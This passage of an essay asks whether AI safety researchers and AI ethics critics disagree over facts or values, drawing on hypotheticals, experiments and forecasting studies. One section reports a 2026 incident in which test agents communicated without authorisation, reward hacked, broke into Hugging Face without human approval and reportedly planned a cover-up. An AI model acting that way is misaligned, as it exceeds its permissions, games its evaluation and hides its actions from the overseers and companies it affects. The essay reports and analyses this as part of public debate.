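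| Only people alive now count | Families | AI project | Families | Families |
| The worst off get extra weight, whenever they live | Families | AI project | Families | AI project |
| Small chances of rescue can't add up against one person's ruin | Families | Families | Families | Families |
| Whoever runs the algorithm must stop it before helping others | Families | Families | Families | Families |

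(The fourth position uses the square-root weighting and, like the second, gives no value to creating extra people.)

All six positions agree if the risk is negligible, partly because the funder has only two options. The $100 million could instead buy enough bednets to save about 25,000 lives. A former safety researcher who thinks an accusation is half as bad as a death would buy the bednets. A critic who objects to a state that treats poor people as suspects would still spend the money on the families, even after checking the arithmetic. They would no longer disagree about AI, but they would still disagree about whether justice or cost-effectiveness should guide the funder.

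They might not agree on how small a risk must be to count as negligible. If the risk is one in a trillion, the AI project saves an expected hundredth of a life if 100 trillion people are still to come, but 100 million lives if 10²⁴ are. Someone who counts all 10²⁴ lives would keep choosing the AI project until the risk fell below about 1 in 3 quadrillion, so evidence that convinced everyone else the risk was negligible might never convince her.

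The near settlement resembles what Evan Hubinger believes. In that case, people who hold four of the six positions would choose the AI project. Someone who holds the fifth would object only because the funder's contribution is so small, and would probably support a treaty that halved the danger. The sixth position is a duty to stop one's own wrongs first. It would rarely keep a government from signing a treaty, since the government could switch off its algorithm and sign in the same week.

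People who agreed on the need to prevent the catastrophe could still disagree about how. To reduce the danger, a government might license three companies and monitor everybody else's computers, or it might make every developer pay for any damage and open its systems to inspection. A utilitarian would choose whichever method reduced the risk more, after counting the side effects. A critic who fears concentrated power might accept a somewhat higher risk to avoid giving three companies so much power. But the two groups have some fears in common. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, complains in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people increasingly let AI make decisions such as whom to kill in a war. Critics of automated policing and benefits decisions make a similar complaint about delegating power to machines.

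If the risk is one in a million and the future is vast, only the first position favors the AI project. The project has a 1 in 10 billion chance of making a difference, so in expectation it saves 100 trillion lives on that position and 0.8 lives on the views that count only deaths. Someone who values every possible life could still choose the families by refusing to let such a small chance decide the matter. If only 100 trillion people are still to be born, the project saves 10,000 lives in expectation even on the first position, so every position favors the families. Only longtermists who are willing to act on tiny probabilities would therefore choose the AI project, and AE Studio's survey suggests that most effective altruists don't put longtermist causes first.

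The distant settlement divides people who care only about those alive today from nearly everyone else who compares totals. The AI project would prevent 500,000 expected deaths among people alive in 200 years and none among people alive today. A discount rate of 1% a year favors the project, but a rate of 2% favors the families. A patient longtermist might choose neither option and invest the money instead. At 3% above inflation, $100 million would grow to about $8.4 billion in 150 years, and safety researchers would by then know far more about the systems they had to control. Waiting would free today's researchers to work on today's harms, but it would give the families nothing.

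Safety researchers mostly think the world resembles the near settlement, and critics mostly think the danger is negligible. Someone who held any of four of the six positions would change her recommendation if she switched from one of these forecasts to the other. The positions are simplified, and a real person may hold several at once, but most of these differences in values wouldn't produce the current dispute if people agreed on the forecast. They matter more when the danger is very unlikely or very far off.

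### The distraction objection

Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Gary Marcus (2026), for example, writes in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that AI already causes harm and that the constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made the situation worse.

The objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms combines a factual claim, that attention is fixed and so any given to extinction is taken from present harms, with a value judgement that present harms come first. It needs both. Without the value judgement, a safety researcher could equally call an article about biased hiring software a distraction from extinction. And if attention isn't fixed, people can put present harms first without asking anyone to stop talking about extinction.

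Meredith Whittaker relies on both a factual claim and a value judgement. In the interview that Belshaw quotes, she calls waiting for a threat to everyone "another way of sitting on our hands while these harms play out". Somebody could measure the delay she describes, but no measurement would change her judgement that the people now at risk shouldn't have to wait.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the factual claim that warnings about existential risk distract people from immediate harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, then asked how worried they were about different dangers. The headlines about catastrophic risk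 made people more worried about catastrophe, but didn't make them less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they had read, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs than about extinction.

The result is strong evidence against one version of the objection, that people who read about extinction stop caring about bias. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Emma Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further. It treats the study as a refutation of the distraction objection and argues that when someone claims one worry crowds out another, people should generally assume the claim is false.

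That goes too far, because critics might also fear losing press coverage and funding. A person can worry about two dangers at once, but the time a journalist spends or the money a foundation gives to one can't also go to the other. The experiments measured what members of the public felt after reading headlines. They didn't measure how editors, legislators or donors divide their time and money, or what happens after months of coverage.

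Extinction warnings may also be less effective at mobilising people than either group assumes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people for a paper on involving the public in AI governance. They argue that campaigns about existential risk haven't produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They also argue that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, even a campaigner who cares only about extinction has a reason to talk about present harms. However, the test predates the alarm of September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation posts reached far more people than most campaigns do.

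Timnit Gebru's version of the objection could hold even if people stayed concerned about present harms. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) introduces an interview in which Gebru calls what is happening "regulatory capture". She argues that technology leaders describe their products as superintelligent, then lobby to police themselves so that nobody holds them liable under existing laws. On this account, the public could be as angry as ever about biased algorithms while politicians used that anger to pass rules the companies preferred.

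Two days before the interview, President Trump and technology executives signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. That fits her prediction, since a company avoiding liability would want voluntary standards. But it doesn't show that the extinction warnings caused the outcome. Without them, the same government might have asked the companies for nothing. To find out, someone would need to compare places where the warnings were prominent with places where they weren't, and see which enforced their existing laws.

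The experiments have weakened the claim that fear of extinction makes ordinary people indifferent to present harms. They leave open whether that fear diverts money, expert time and legislation from those harms. They also don't affect the value claim, which matters only where those resources are limited. A critic who learned that extinction warnings had doubled the budget for auditing welfare algorithms could no longer call those warnings a distraction, although she might still resent that they had worked when earlier warnings about present harms had not.

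### The incidents of 2026 as a partial test

Evidence that might have changed some forecasts emerged in the summer of 2026. Much of it came from an incident in July, when AI agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published a report on it in August. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, investigated at OpenAI's invitation and published another.

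METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were trying more to learn how the test was scored than to steal the answers. *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (Olson, 2026) summarises the causes OpenAI gave as unauthorised communication, extreme persistence on difficult tasks and reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend.

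No human knew about or approved the break-in, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026). But the agents didn't copy themselves out of OpenAI's systems. The model's weights stayed on the company's computers, so OpenAI could still shut the agents down. The Nation adds that the agents planned a cover-up, and that Anthropic later disclosed break-ins by its own agents at four companies, and Meta at one.

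Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She feared that later groups of agents would conceal their actions better, so nobody would get such a clear warning again.

Critics drew a different conclusion from the same events. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who works at the AI Now Institute, blames OpenAI in the institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*. She says very basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident, and that talk of autonomous machines lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. Olson similarly objects to a popular account that compared the agents to a civilisation and their shutdown to death. She points out that OpenAI had noticed warning signs months earlier and failed to act on them.

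Gebru told Democracy Now! on 1 October that technology leaders were advertising superintelligence "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems". A month later, in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she said she could hardly believe she still had to tell the press that "magical machine gods don't exist". Emily Bender had complained in September about whose expertise journalists trusted. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the real answer to the warnings is about how people frame the issue, not the probabilities.

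It would be easy to infer that the critics' position rests on values, since dramatic new evidence didn't change it. But Khlaaf and Gebru don't accept what the evidence is supposed to show. They think careless engineering explains the incident, and somebody who believes that has no reason to raise her estimate of extinction. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, was still disputing in late October that the agents had "hacked" anything, on the grounds that OpenAI hadn't properly restricted them. (A burglar who finds the door unlocked is still a burglar, but Higgins is right that the lock was OpenAI's job.)

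The two explanations are compatible. If a chemical plant explodes after its managers skip an inspection, the managers are to blame, but the explosion is also evidence of what those chemicals do when handled carelessly. Khlaaf could be right that ordinary precautions would have stopped these agents even if Cotra is right that the same precautions might not stop more capable ones. Their remaining disagreement would be over a forecast of whether good engineering will keep up.

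They may also agree on much of what should happen next. OpenAI promised changes to its research infrastructure, testing and monitoring, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. A critic who distrusts the company and a safety researcher who fears its next model both have reason to want outsiders to check those changes rather than take OpenAI's word for them.

The incident could have revealed a value disagreement only if it had persuaded critics that a future group of agents might kill a great many people. If some critics had accepted that and still wanted to put welfare algorithms first, their values would explain that choice. None of the reactions described here was of that kind, and we can't tell from the safety researchers' reactions what they would do if they thought the danger was imaginary.

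Gebru told Duran that in 2015 she asked Elon Musk why he worried so much about AI, and whether climate change wasn't the existential risk. By her account, he answered that climate change wouldn't kill everyone, but AI could. He was making a forecast about each danger, and also assuming that killing everyone puts a danger in a separate class. Gebru could have accepted both forecasts for the sake of argument and still rejected that assumption. If AI has a small chance of killing everyone and climate change is certain to ruin hundreds of millions of lives, many people would say that climate change comes first, though Parfit's answer would have depended on how small the chance was.

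### Studies of why experts disagree

In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, reported on an "adversarial collaboration" meant to find out why informed people disagree about AI risk. The institute brought together 22 people with opposing views and asked them to identify what might change their minds. The concerned group, made up of experts on AI or existential risk, gave a median estimate of 20% for the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, most of whom were "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median estimate of 0.12%.

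Neither group moved much towards the other. The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and should bring the two estimates closer. One of the best was whether an organisation such as METR would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap. The Hugging Face agents met part of that description by getting into another company's systems, but they didn't copy themselves out of OpenAI's.

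The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when such harm might come. The sceptics' view is closer to the case where the risk is distant than to the case where it is negligible. If the risk is distant, what people should do can depend on how much weight they give to future generations, so two participants who agreed on every date might still have disagreed about how much to spend now.

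The institute's project suggests that safety researchers and sceptical forecasters differ mainly in their forecasts and in how they weigh arguments about unprecedented events. It can't show that safety researchers and AI ethics critics differ in the same way, because the sceptical forecasters were not ethics critics. A superforecaster who doubts that AI will kill everyone by 2100 may hold any view on colonialism, surveillance or who should control technology.

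*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. The models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI risk and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. The models then paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments about the same risk and searched for where they conflicted.

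For existential risk, they compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones. The table shows how often each kind of premise appeared in the arguments and how often it was the root of a disagreement, meaning one that would remain even if another point were resolved. Disagreements about definitions make up the rest.

| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
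| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements are about causal claims and forecasts, and about one in nine are about values. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun, a computer scientist, thinks people exaggerate the dangers of AI, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. They disagree about whether progress will be gradual enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

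The study found a different pattern for AI companions. Values accounted for a third of those disagreements, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute evidence that a chatbot can reduce loneliness, but he thinks human company is better, and no measurement of loneliness would settle that. Disagreements about employment were mostly about forecasts, though one pair of guests, Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio, also disagreed about values. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for urgent help for those it harms. Their disagreement is close to the critics' question about who bears the harm.

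Values may well be easier to miss than forecasts in this kind of study. Koçak and colleagues found that speakers left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated, compared with about 5% of their forecasts. They respond that the models recovered unstated premises too. They add that an earlier adversarial collaboration, which gave participants months to bring up their values, also traced the disagreement mainly to forecasts and causal beliefs. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 extracted arguments they checked, which is reassuring about how well the models interpreted what people said. But when a speaker leaves a value unstated, the reconstruction is still a guess, and the model will probably attribute an ordinary value to the speaker.

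A bigger limitation is that the study compared people who think AI will turn out well with people who think it will turn out badly. Ethics critics and safety researchers also disagree about priorities, such as whether to spend the next $100 million on preventing extinction or on preventing wrongful accusations. Two people who agree that extinction is unacceptable, as LeCun and Yampolskiy can, might still disagree about how to spend the money, and the study would not record that disagreement.

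A better study would give ethics critics and safety researchers the same invented facts and ask each person to spend a budget under each settlement, including the near and negligible ones. If critics moved most of the money to the AI project in the near settlement, and safety researchers moved it away in the negligible one, that would strongly support the factual explanation.

### Whether anyone can settle the facts separately

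Some philosophers would object that this exercise depends on a division between facts and values that doesn't exist. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), Hilary Putnam argued that many ordinary words describe and evaluate at the same time. A historian who calls an emperor cruel is both reporting how he treated people and condemning him, and nobody can neatly separate the two.

Many of the words used in the argument over Hugging Face both describe the incident and assign blame for it. The Foundation for American Innovation describes the agents as having "gone rogue", which suggests that they disobeyed somebody. Khlaaf calls the incident a failure of responsibility, which puts the fault with the company. Olson worries that words like "conspiracy" lead readers to blame software for what managers did. People who had read every message the agents sent could still disagree about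 which description was accurate, and part of that disagreement would be about who deserved the blame.

Values also influence which facts people look for. If donors pay for forecasts of extinction and nobody pays to count wrongful accusations, there will be many estimates of the first and few of the second. Abeba Birhane would add that people who live with an injustice are better placed to recognise it, so the choice of whom to ask affects what gets recorded. Bender makes a similar complaint about how journalists choose their experts. People who fear different mistakes will also demand different amounts of evidence before they call anything settled, which is the problem of inductive risk.

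These are good reasons to distrust anyone who claims to have sorted every sentence in the dispute into facts and values. But the test of the funder's choice only requires two people to accept one description for one decision, and they can usually find a neutral one. For example, they can replace "the agents hacked Hugging Face" with "the agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and no human had given permission". Putnam himself thought that distinguishing facts from values was useful for some purposes, as long as nobody believed that every statement had to be purely one or the other.

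Stipulating the facts works better in some cases than in others. People can understand "Everyone on Earth will be dead by 2036" without agreeing on anything about ethics. "The office wrongly accused 30,000 families" is harder to stipulate, because someone has to decide what counts as fraud and whether a missing signature is a reason to demand €20,000. Stipulating the number of wrongful accusations therefore settles a few moral questions in advance, in the critics' favour.

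A person's values may also change when the facts do. A critic might sincerely say that present harms come first, but partly because no other danger has ever seemed real to her. She might stop saying it if she came to believe that AI had a one in ten chance of killing her daughter within the decade. A safety researcher who learned that the danger was imaginary might keep working on the problem anyway, and realize that he cared more about an interesting problem than about saving lives. Neither could be sure of this beforehand, so what people say they would do if the facts were settled is only a prediction.
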